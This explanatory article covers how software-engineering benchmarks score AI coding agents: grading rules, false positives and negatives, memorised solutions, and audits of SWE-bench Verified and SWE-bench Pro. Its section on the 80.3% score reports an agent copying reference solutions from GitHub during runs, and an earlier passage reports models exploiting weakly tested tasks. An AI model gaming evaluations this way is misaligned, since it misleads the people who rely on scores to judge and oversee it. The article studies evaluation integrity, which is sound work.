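# Measuring how well frontier AI models do software engineering: benchmarks, repeated attempts and outside verification

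## How a coding benchmark turns an agent's work into a score

A software engineering benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic check for each answer. Companies that build large language models use these benchmarks to show how well a new model writes and repairs code. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 bug reports and feature requests that human programmers have already resolved in real Python projects. OpenAI, which helped create it in August 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after an audit found faulty tests and signs that models had memorised solutions. Its scoring method is still worth learning because it is simple enough to follow by hand and many other coding benchmarks score code in a similar way.

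A coding benchmark tests an *agent*, which is a language model together with the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from a fresh start.

### One task from start to finish

Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, checks that a new username contains only permitted characters. Robert Grosse reported a bug in that check in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*. Django compared each username with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, in which `^` marks the start of the text, `$` marks the end, and the part in between matches letters, digits, underscores and four punctuation marks. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so a username ending in a line break passed the check. Grosse suggested replacing `^` and `$` with `\A` and `\Z`, because `\Z`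 matches only at the very end of the text.

A Django contributor fixed the bug, and SWE-bench later turned the episode into a task. The task is named `django__django-11099` after the number of the pull request, the proposed code change that Django's maintainers reviewed and merged. For each task, SWE-bench stores the text of the report, the "base commit" (the exact state of the code before the fix), the tests that came with the fix, and the fix itself, called the *reference solution* or gold patch. Of these, the agent gets only the report and the code at the base commit.

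A run begins in a Docker container, a sealed software environment that behaves the same on any machine, with the old version of Django already installed. The agent chooses its own steps. It would typically search for the name of the username check, open the file `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, and find the pattern in two places, once for plain ASCII usernames and once for usernames in any script. It would edit both and perhaps test a username with a line break at the end. When the agent stops, its answer is the patch, a list of the lines removed from and added to the original files. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the reference solution, which changes two lines, replacing `$` with `\Z` in each.

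Then comes the *grader* (or verifier), the tests or scoring rules that decide whether the run succeeded. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, laid down the procedure:

1. Reset the code to the base commit and install it.
2. Add the hidden tests.
3. Apply the agent's patch. If it does not fit the code, try an automatic repair of its formatting; if it still does not fit, the score is zero.
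4. Run the test files and note which tests pass.
5. Compare the outcome with two lists of tests that the benchmark's makers drew up in advance.

The first list holds the *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on the frozen code and pass once the reference solution is in place. They check that the reported problem is fixed. The second holds the *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both before and after the fix and check whether the agent has broken something else. Django's tests include examples of both. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a copy of the test file from a later Django release, has two tests, one for each version of the username check, that require Django to reject a username ending in a line break. The old code accepts those usernames, so both tests fail until someone fixes the pattern. The same file also tests unrelated behaviour. For example, one test requires Django to reject the seven-character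 password "1234567" as too short, and a correct fix to the username pattern doesn't change its result.

Every test on both lists has to pass, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so an agent that corrects the ASCII pattern but overlooks the other pattern gets zero.

The patch can differ from the reference solution and still pass. For example, an agent that took Grosse's suggestion literally would write `\A` where the reference solution keeps `^`. The contributor who worked on the fix found that the two markers behave identically here, so either version passes.

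### From 500 results to one percentage

Each task yields a 1 or a 0, and the score is the average. If x₁ is the result on the first task, x₂ on the second and so on, then

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₅₀₀) / 500

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so an agent that resolves 400 scores 80.0%. With one run per task, the score is an estimate of pass@1, the chance that one run solves a task, averaged over tasks.

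An agent's score depends on which tasks are counted in the denominator. Some runs end without a verdict, and SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* has separate counts for empty patches and for errors, such as a container that did not start or a test run that timed out. SWE-bench's leaderboard defines the score as the percentage of tasks solved, while its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a "resolution rate" as a percentage of the tasks *submitted*. Suppose an agent resolves 400 of 500 tasks, fails 84, and submits nothing for the other 16. Its score is 80.0% by the first definition and 82.6% by the second.

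Some publishers leave tasks out. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs *SWE-bench Verified* itself on models from many developers, uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The effect on scores is usually small. Epoch AI calculated that dropping its 16 tasks would move one published score for GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%, and could shift a score by at most 3.2 points. Still, there is some reason to doubt a one-point lead between two models graded on different subsets.

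The average also doesn't show which tasks an agent solved. AIMS's *SWE-bench Verified* page, from a Stanford laboratory, records this as ones and zeros in a grid of 134 systems by 500 tasks. A system's score is the average of its row. Two systems with similar averages can have very different rows. In one of the 2023 experiments by Jimenez and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 2 solved 110 tasks and a smaller model, SWE-Llama 13b, solved 91, but Claude 2 solved only 42% of the tasks that SWE-Llama had solved.

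### Where the tasks came from

Early tests of code-writing models were much smaller. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, such as add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check the result. Until then, researchers had mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a known answer, which penalises correct programs that look different. Running the code avoids that. OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try at each, and GPT-3 solved none. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, and GitHub already contained solutions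 to many existing problems.

SWE-bench also uses tests to score answers, but its tasks come from large existing codebases. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and dropped every case where the code would not install or no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The average codebase has 438,000 lines and a typical fix changes about 15 of them, so finding the right place is a good part of the work. A typical task has one test that fails before the human fix and passes after it (fail-to-pass) and 51 that pass both before and after (pass-to-pass).

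Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench. Many of the tasks were unfair. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three developers reviewing each task. The reviewers scored each task from 0 to 3 on whether the report gave enough information and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A score of 2 or more from any one reviewer removed the task. This rule and a filter for other serious problems removed 68.3% of the tasks reviewed. From the roughly 540 that remained, the team built a set of 500 by including as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

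On the new set, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% to 33.2%. Some of that rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but success rates also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. However, as Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, the selection favours clearly written reports with one well-defined solution, and most engineers' daily work is messier.

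### The model, the harness and the budget

Claude 2 scored 1.96% by writing each whole patch in a single reply, without working as an agent. A keyword search chose the files it received along with the report. When Jimenez and colleagues instead gave the same model the files that the human programmer had edited, it solved 4.8% of the same tasks, judged by the same tests.

A language model by itself only produces text. The *harness*, also called a scaffold, is the software around it that supplies tools, prompts and limits. Epoch AI's standard harness is a simple loop. The model receives the report, short instructions and three tools, one to run commands and two to view or edit files. It writes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. The instructions tell the model not to change the tests, since the grader will use the project's own.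 Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes the project's history after the report, because it contains the human fix.

The harness also enforces a *token budget*. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI allows 2 million new tokens per run, plus 20 million "cached" ones, which are earlier parts of the conversation that the model reads again. The cached allowance is much larger because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, 100 turns produce 200,000 tokens of new text but about 10 million tokens of rereading, and 200 turns produce about 40 million tokens of rereading. At that rate, a model would reach Epoch AI's cached limit at around turn 140 and have to submit whatever it had. Epoch AI has seen models reach the limits only in odd cases, such as getting stuck in a loop.

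*Reasoning effort* is a related setting. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and their developers let users choose how long it may run, often as low, medium or high. At higher effort, a model uses more tokens and often solves more tasks, so one model can have several legitimate scores.

How much does the harness matter? These pairs of results each hold the model constant:

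| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | 2.7%, early file-retrieval harness | 28.3%, CodeR | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | 23%, SWE-agent | 33.2%, Agentless | Brand and Denain |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 62.3% | 70.2%, custom harness | Brand and Denain |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | 33%, Epoch AI's tools | 57.6%, Agentless (DeepSeek's figure) | Brand and Denain |

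Brand and Denain's conclusion that harnesses matter as much as models is probably a little strong. Some harnesses generate several candidate patches and pick one, so part of the gain comes from extra computing. Some of the low scores reflect a poor fit between model and tools. In Epoch AI's own tests, certain models often failed runs only because they could not call the tools correctly. An elaborate harness is also not always necessary. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reached 65% on the Verified set with mini-SWE-agent, a harness of 100 lines of Python.

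Scores still depend on the setup, even with stronger models. In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its harness, environments and token limits and reran key models, and scores improved significantly. Because it changed all of these at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Its main chart now leaves out the older results. A score therefore describes a model in a particular harness, at a particular effort level and budget, details that a claim like "model X scores 80%" mostly omits.

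### Who publishes the scores

Most people first see a benchmark score in a developer's announcement of its own model. The developer chooses the harness, the effort setting and sometimes the subset of tasks, and can choose the ones that suit the model best.

The benchmark's owners also publish scores. One SWE-bench leaderboard accepts all kinds of systems, including ones that make several attempts and review them, and marks the entries that the SWE-bench team ran or checked itself. In another view, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, so they all use the same harness. But the team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the harness are not necessarily comparable, because the two versions take instructions from the model in different ways.

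Third-party evaluators, such as Epoch AI, are organisations separate from the developer that measure the model themselves. Princeton hosts another outside leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which saves money by using a random 50 of the 500 tasks, but each task then moves the score by two percentage points. These groups are not entirely separate. OpenAI, a developer, helped select the Verified tasks, and the SWE-bench team thanks both OpenAI and Anthropic for their support.

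A score such as 80% leaves three questions open, no matter who publishes it. The first is whether the grading was correct, since tests can reject good patches and accept bad ones. The second is whether the agent would get the same result again. An agent that corrected both username patterns today may miss one of them tomorrow, and a single run per task is not enough to tell how often that happens. The third is who measured the score, which harness they used, and what stake they had in the result.

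## Wrong grades and memorised solutions

A grader can reject a correct solution (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*). Even a correct grade can mislead if the model's training data included the benchmark's tasks or solutions, which is called *contamination*. A memorised fix still counts as a pass under the benchmark's rules, but it is poor evidence of how the model would handle a new bug.

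### How grading errors distort a score

Let p be the true success rate, the share of runs that really solve their task. Let FN be the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and FP the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then

observed score = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP

The first term counts correct solutions that pass, and the second counts wrong ones that pass. FN is the fraction of correct solutions that fail, and FP is the fraction of wrong solutions that pass.

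Suppose FN is 20% and FP is 10%. Model A truly solves 80% of tasks. In 100 runs it produces 80 correct solutions, of which 64 pass, and 20 wrong ones, of which 2 pass, so it scores 66%. Model B truly solves 60%. By the same reasoning it gets 48 + 4 = 52%. The true gap of 20 points has shrunk to 14. Rearranging the formula shows why:

observed score = FP + p(1 − FN − FP)

This grader multiplies any difference in p by 1 − FN − FP, which is 0.7 here. Even a perfect model would score only 80%.

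The same error rates raise a weak model's score and lower a strong model's. A model that truly solves 5% of tasks would score 13.5%, because nearly all its solutions are wrong and a tenth of those pass. One that truly solves 95% would score 76.5%, because the tests reject some of its correct solutions. Tests that reject good patches hardly affected the results when Claude 2 was solving 2% of SWE-bench, but they matter much more now that models solve most tasks.

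The error rates can also differ between models. Suppose two models both correctly solve 70% of tasks, but one tends to use the function names that the hidden tests require, so its FN is 5% while the other's is 20%. The first scores 69.5% and the second 59%, a gap of 10.5 points even though they are equally skilled.

### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

The 2024 clean-up that produced SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove tasks with unfair tests. By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked any fault they flagged.

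The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow, requiring implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide, checking for behaviour that the task description did not mention. The other 7 (5.1%) had assorted faults.

The 82 tasks are 59% of the 138 that OpenAI audited, but only 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose the 138 because a strong model struggled with them, so one would expect unfair tests to be more common among them. It did not audit the other 362, which o3 solved consistently. Their tests therefore can't be rejecting every reasonable solution, but they may well accept some wrong ones.

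The task `pylint-dev__pylint-4551`, for example, has a narrow test. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, comes with a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user asked for the diagrams to show type hints, which are labels that record what kind of value a variable holds. The human programmer who added this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name, although the name does not appear in the user's request. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails on the import, before any test checks its diagrams.

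The tests in `sympy__sympy-18199` check more than the task description asks for. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function missed it. The task description covers only this bug. The human-written pull request also closed two other reports about the same function, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

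Tests like these are common wherever tasks come from real pull requests, because the programmers wrote them to check one particular change. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two families of AI models to audit SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training agents. For every fault they reported, the models had to write an alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. They judged that 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%) reject a valid alternative, though for 128 of these only one of the two families stood by the verdict. Whether an alternative is valid is partly a matter of judgement, both here and in the human audits.

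### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's February audit was a poor way to find false positives, since it started from tasks that a model often failed. Other researchers have looked for them directly. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, cite a count of 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about 5% of the set, whose tests still accepted wrong patches a year after the benchmark's release. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, deliberately created wrong patches for a small sample of tasks and got one past the tests on more than a quarter of them. The share of tasks found to be weakly tested thus depends a good deal on how hard somebody tries to fool the tests, and an agent making an honest attempt would fool them less often. But Rajan also found that models do clearly better on the weakly tested tasks than on other tasks that humans had rated equally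 difficult, as one would expect if some of their passes are undeserved.

The bad patches often have serious errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated stronger tests and examined 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 46% had basic logic errors and 29% fixed the main case but missed related parts of the code. The rest confused data types, such as text and numbers, or failed on boundary cases, such as empty input.

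### What the models remembered

The February audit also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. In one of them, `django__django-14725`, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django may have added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1, and the model then implemented it. The detail missing from the description came from the model's memory, much as with the ten-point lead in the example above.

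OpenAI then searched systematically for such memorisation. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference solution and tests for each task, and had it prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns. One judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much.

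All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. Given a fragment of a Django bug report, GPT-5.2 named the class and method that the fix changed and wrote out the exact new condition. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment that a fix had removed from Astropy, an astronomy library. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier `django__django-11099`, which is the username task from the previous section. It described the bug and produced the reference solution, with `\Z` in both patterns and the correct line numbers.

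This is strong evidence that the models had seen these tasks, but weaker evidence about their scores. OpenAI published selected examples but not how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. Also, a model that recalls a task only after persistent questioning may not use that memory in an ordinary run. The `edit_only` case is stronger evidence about scores because the memory appeared while the model was working normally.

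Outside researchers had reached similar suspicions earlier. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the name of a project and the text of a bug report, and asked which file needed changing. Without access to the code, a model should often have no way to tell. They ran the same test on other collections of bug reports for comparison. These are the results for o3, the best performer:

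| Source of the bug reports | All reports | Reports that contain no file path |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer reports from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

A model could name the right file without having seen the answer. A programmer who knows Django well could probably guess that the username check is in `validators.py`. But knowledge of the projects can't fully explain the drop on newer reports, because those come from the same projects. Part of the drop may come from the wording, since the reviewers who built SWE-bench Verified favoured clear reports, which make the file easier to guess.

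Liang and colleagues also removed whole functions from the code and asked models to rewrite them. They measured the share of five-token sequences that matched the human's version. For Claude 4 Opus, it was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on the newer reports. In a third test, models saw only the code just before where the fix belonged. They reproduced at least one piece of the fix exactly on 11.7% to 31.6% of tasks, depending on the model. This result has no comparison group, and some fixes are short enough to match by chance.

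Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, ran a stricter version of the file test, in which the model had to name every file that the fix changed. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet did this on 65% and 63% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on only 8% to 19% of tasks in two other collections. This gap is probably inflated, because some of it may come from fixes in the other collections touching more files. When one correct file was enough, the models reached 73% and 71% on SWE-bench Verified and 30% to 45% on the other collections, a roughly twofold gap.

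Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much familiarity adds to a score by disguising the projects and running agents on the same tasks again. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files, functions and classes (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. They then translated each agent's patch back and graded it with the usual tests. Four models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. GPT-5.4-mini's, for example, fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. For the three models on which they tried each change separately, rewording the report lowered scores by at most two points, while renaming lowered them by six to seven.

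One objection is that the disguise makes the code harder for anybody to understand. A name like `QuerySet` hints at what the class does, while `LedgerSuite` is misleading. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model, so it could not have memorised the fixes. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. That supports the memory explanation, but the test is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the model lost about a quarter of its successes when the code was disguised. The same loss here would have been four or five tasks, and chance could easily hide a difference of that size. The drop of 6 to 14 points is therefore best read as an upper range for the effect of memory on these four models.

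*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes a different probe, comparing a model's answers across separate sessions on the theory that a memorised solution will be the same every time. This may work for long patches, but a model that reasoned its way to a two-line fix, like the one in the username task, would also give the same answer each time.

Developers can also screen for memorised solutions themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe checking several SWE-bench sets for signs of memorisation and leaving the suspicious tasks out of the headline scores. This removes some inflation, but it gives the developer another choice that affects the score.

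### Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, which also provides evaluation services to AI developers. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. The tasks are longer than those in SWE-bench Verified, and each has a human-written list of requirements. OpenAI's memory probe had found fewer and milder cases of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete reference solution.

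The first large challenge to its grading came in May 2026 from Datacurve, a startup. As VentureBeat reported, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a language model judge whether each of the roughly 900 patches solved its task. It compared these verdicts with the official grades. The published error figures are 8.5% for wrong solutions accepted and 24% for correct solutions rejected.

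The 8.5% and 24% must be shares of all the runs that Datacurve reviewed. VentureBeat wrote that the graders rejected correct implementations "24% of the time", which sounds like the conditional rate FN, but the same article gives the total share of wrong verdicts as 32%. If 8.5% and 24% were conditional rates, the total error rate would be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%. Their sum is 32.5%, close to the reported total.

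The conditional rates are higher. If half of the reviewed solutions were truly correct, FN would be 24/50, or 48%, and FP would be 8.5/50, or 17%. The factor 1 − FN − FP would then be 0.35, so a true gap of 20 points between two models would appear as 7 points. Putting 24% and 8.5% directly into the formula would instead give a factor of 0.675 and a gap of 13.5 points. The official grades would also understate the average success rate by 15.5 points (24 − 8.5), whatever the share of correct solutions.

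The exact figures are uncertain. The judge was a language model and makes mistakes. And 900 runs on 30 tasks are much less informative than 900 runs on 900 tasks, because one unfair test can spoil all 30 runs on its task. Seven such tasks would be enough to produce a rejection rate of 23%, and another random draw of tasks might have included four or ten.

Datacurve also had a commercial interest in the audit, which it published to launch a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. DeepSWE has 113 tasks with purpose-built graders. By Datacurve's own count, these graders wrongly accepted only 0.3% of runs and wrongly rejected 1.1%.

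Within days an outsider found problems in DeepSWE too. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran a basic check by submitting each task's reference solution to that task's grader. All 113 failed at first, and Kim found that the test machine lacked software the graders needed. With that installed, 109 reference solutions passed and four still failed, even when rerun alone. The cause is unknown, but it might be faulty tasks, tests that fail at random, or a change in outside software since Datacurve built the tasks.

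Four bad tasks in 113 are compatible with Datacurve's low error rates, since a random sample of 30 would miss all four about 29% of the time. Even with those four, DeepSWE looks far better than SWE-bench Pro. But Kim's check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar, and it can't detect a grader that accepts wrong solutions or rejects correct ones that differ from the reference. Datacurve also advertised the tasks as free of contamination. Kim checked one task for this and found no trace of its solution in the project's public code or discussions, but did not check the other 112.

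### The July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit of the benchmark's 731 tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and retracted its recommendation of five months earlier.

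These are shares of the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4% in the February audit. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16.4%. By this comparison, the recommended replacement had a larger share of faulty tasks than the benchmark it replaced, although the two audits chose their tasks differently and the second used better tools for finding faults.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. *Overly strict tests* and *underspecified prompts* are new names for narrow and wide tests. *Misleading prompts* point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. *Low-coverage tests* check too little, so incomplete work can pass. The first three types mainly produce false negatives, and the fourth produces false positives.

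Like Datacurve, OpenAI had a stake in the matter. It builds models that compete on these benchmarks, and The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* pointed out that it announced the retraction around the release of its new GPT-5.6 Sol model. Scale AI had the opposite interest, but its own review, discussed below, found a similar number of faulty tasks.

### How could a model score 80.3%?

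Models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, any score above 70% needs an explanation.

A score of 80.3% on the 731 tasks means about 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105. A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score 72.6% by the first count and 65.9% by the second.

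Weak tests explain a good part of this, because a task whose tests check too little is broken but easier to pass than it should be. The agent-assisted review put about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in this group, and weak tests were the engineers' most common label on about 69 tasks (9.4%). Even if the model passed all of these tasks and every sound task, at least 26 passes remain unexplained using the review's count, and at least 36 using the engineers' count.

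Some of the remaining passes probably came from good guesses. An agent can sometimes pass an underspecified task by following the conventions of the surrounding code, or by picking the more natural of two readings. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the paper on Scale AI's repair of the benchmark, gives some evidence for this. The paper looks at 27 tasks whose instructions Scale AI had corrected. Before the correction, nine of these had been passed by at least one of the agent setups tried, and the other 18 by none. The reviewers may also have been too strict in places, given that OpenAI's two reviews differ by 49 tasks.

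Memory could have helped, as with `edit_only`, by supplying names and details missing from the instructions. There is less evidence of this for SWE-bench Pro than for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's February probe found only limited recall of Pro, but it tested models older than those that set the later records.

The remaining explanation is cheating, in particular by agents that look up the human fix during the run. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and that it still solved only 237 of them once they blocked GitHub. The other 114 make up 15.6 points of its score, more than enough to account for the unexplained passes. The independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because of copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI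 coding test is broken*.

Weak tests and copying are therefore the best-supported explanations. How much each contributed to the 80.3% is unclear because OpenAI did not report which broken tasks the model passed, and Dan and colleagues did not name the model that copied.

### Scale AI's repair

Scale AI's main answer to the criticism was a repaired version of the benchmark, which it released with Reflection AI in October 2026. Dan and colleagues used AI agents to search for faults, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours checking what the agents found. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642.

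Of the 480 tasks that were changed, out of 731, 223 had task-specific changes only to the files that control grading, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of a project's entire collection. The figure of 480, more than twice OpenAI's lower count, therefore probably overstates how many tasks were broken. Three categories resemble OpenAI's four: requirements missing from the instructions (141 tasks), instructions that contradict the tests (15) and tests that check too little (34). They add up to 190 tasks, or 26%, close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent-assisted review. The two teams may not have picked the same tasks, but such similar totals from a benchmark's owner and its critic make the estimate of 25% to 30% look fairly solid.

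One repaired task, from the security scanner vuls, required agents to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the instructions led agents to use its folder's name instead, and some reported "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample", because the reference solution removes the ".app" ending. No agent setup had passed the task before the engineers added a sentence about the ending. Afterwards, all five systems they tested solved it. In a discarded task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache (a store of recently used data), so a cache that never saved or returned anything would have passed.

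When instructions were faulty, the engineers corrected them rather than altering the tests to match. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to solve the task from the new instructions alone. This is a better safeguard than asking reviewers whether a task seems fair, because it produces an independent solution that must pass the tests.

On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four tasks (99.4%), and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. Faults in the benchmark apparently caused most of the failures that had kept strong models well below 100% on the old version. The result is slightly biased, because Dan and colleagues looked for faults by examining the failed runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They were therefore more likely to notice tests that were unfair to those two models than tests that were unfair to others.

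The new version also cuts agents off from the internet during a run and grades every patch on a clean copy of the code. Neither measure affects what a model learned in training. The projects and their fixes were public before any of the tested models existed, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out memorisation. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, so that there is no public fix to memorise.

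## Complex tasks and graders that look beyond the tests

Even with perfect grading and no memorised solutions, SWE-bench Verified would mostly measure small jobs. The developers who reviewed its tasks estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer who knew the code. Brand and Denain report that the reviewers put 39% of the tasks at under 15 minutes and another 52% at between 15 minutes and an hour. They estimated more than four hours for only three of the 500 tasks. The quickest tasks require changing five lines of code on average, and about 87% of all the tasks are bug fixes.

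A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small, well-described bugs in famous Python projects, but weaker evidence that it can add a large feature to an unfamiliar product or write code that other programmers will want to keep. Several groups have since built benchmarks for that kind of work.

### What makes a task complex

Size is the easiest aspect of a task's complexity to measure. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks whose median reference solution changes 471 lines across 4.5 files, about 30 times as many lines as a typical SWE-bench fix. But a long change can be easy, since renaming a function throughout a project may touch hundreds of lines and require little thought. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that FrontierCode is harder for agents than DeepSWE, even though its patches are smaller.

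A task also gets harder when the instructions leave more for the agent to work out. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) reports that the benchmark's instructions are about half as long as SWE-bench Pro's, while its reference solutions are about five times as long. Some requirements are left out of instructions because any good engineer would take them for granted. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that describes a bug in one part of the code when a related part has the same bug, and a thorough engineer would fix both.

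Vrdoljak and colleagues let task authors rely on unwritten conventions that an agent can discover by reading the project, but not on facts that appear nowhere in it. The agent can therefore find the missing information, unlike with the underspecified prompts that OpenAI counted as faults in SWE-bench Pro.

Unfamiliar code is another source of difficulty, and benchmarks built from well-known projects contain little of it. Professional code should also be maintainable, meaning that other programmers can understand it and change it safely. Two patches can behave identically but differ greatly in maintainability, which tests of behaviour don't measure.

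### Finding tasks that models have not seen

Mining public project history, as SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro do, is the easiest way to get tasks because a program can collect them by the thousand. It also leads to the memorised fixes and narrow tests that the audits found. Scale AI keeps some SWE-bench Pro tasks private.

SWE-rebench, which Vrdoljak and colleagues cite, tests a model only on tasks newer than its training data. A model whose training data end in June can't have memorised a fix written in August. An automated pipeline makes each task easy to collect, but the collecting never ends, because the next model's training data may include this month's tasks. Scores from different months also come from different tasks, which makes them harder to compare. The fixes are still public, so an agent with internet access could look them up.

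Private code gives stronger protection. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from codebases licensed from real businesses. In one, the agent must repair an invoicing service that has stopped charging tax. Each business on the platform handles tax differently, some customers are exempt, and the agent has to discover much of this from the code. Neither the code nor the solution is on the public internet, so this is also the best test here of work in unfamiliar code. However, Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so each counts for a tenth of the score. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for the kinds of faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

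The remaining option is to write new tasks. Datacurve did this for DeepSWE, and Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers, did it for ExpertCrowd-SWE. Toptal's task writers could not use bugs that somebody had already fixed in public, and they had to keep their solutions unpublished. This protects against memorised fixes, but the projects are still public, and models have probably trained on their code. New tasks can also leak into training data once they are published, so Toptal released 24 of its 100 tasks and kept the rest private.

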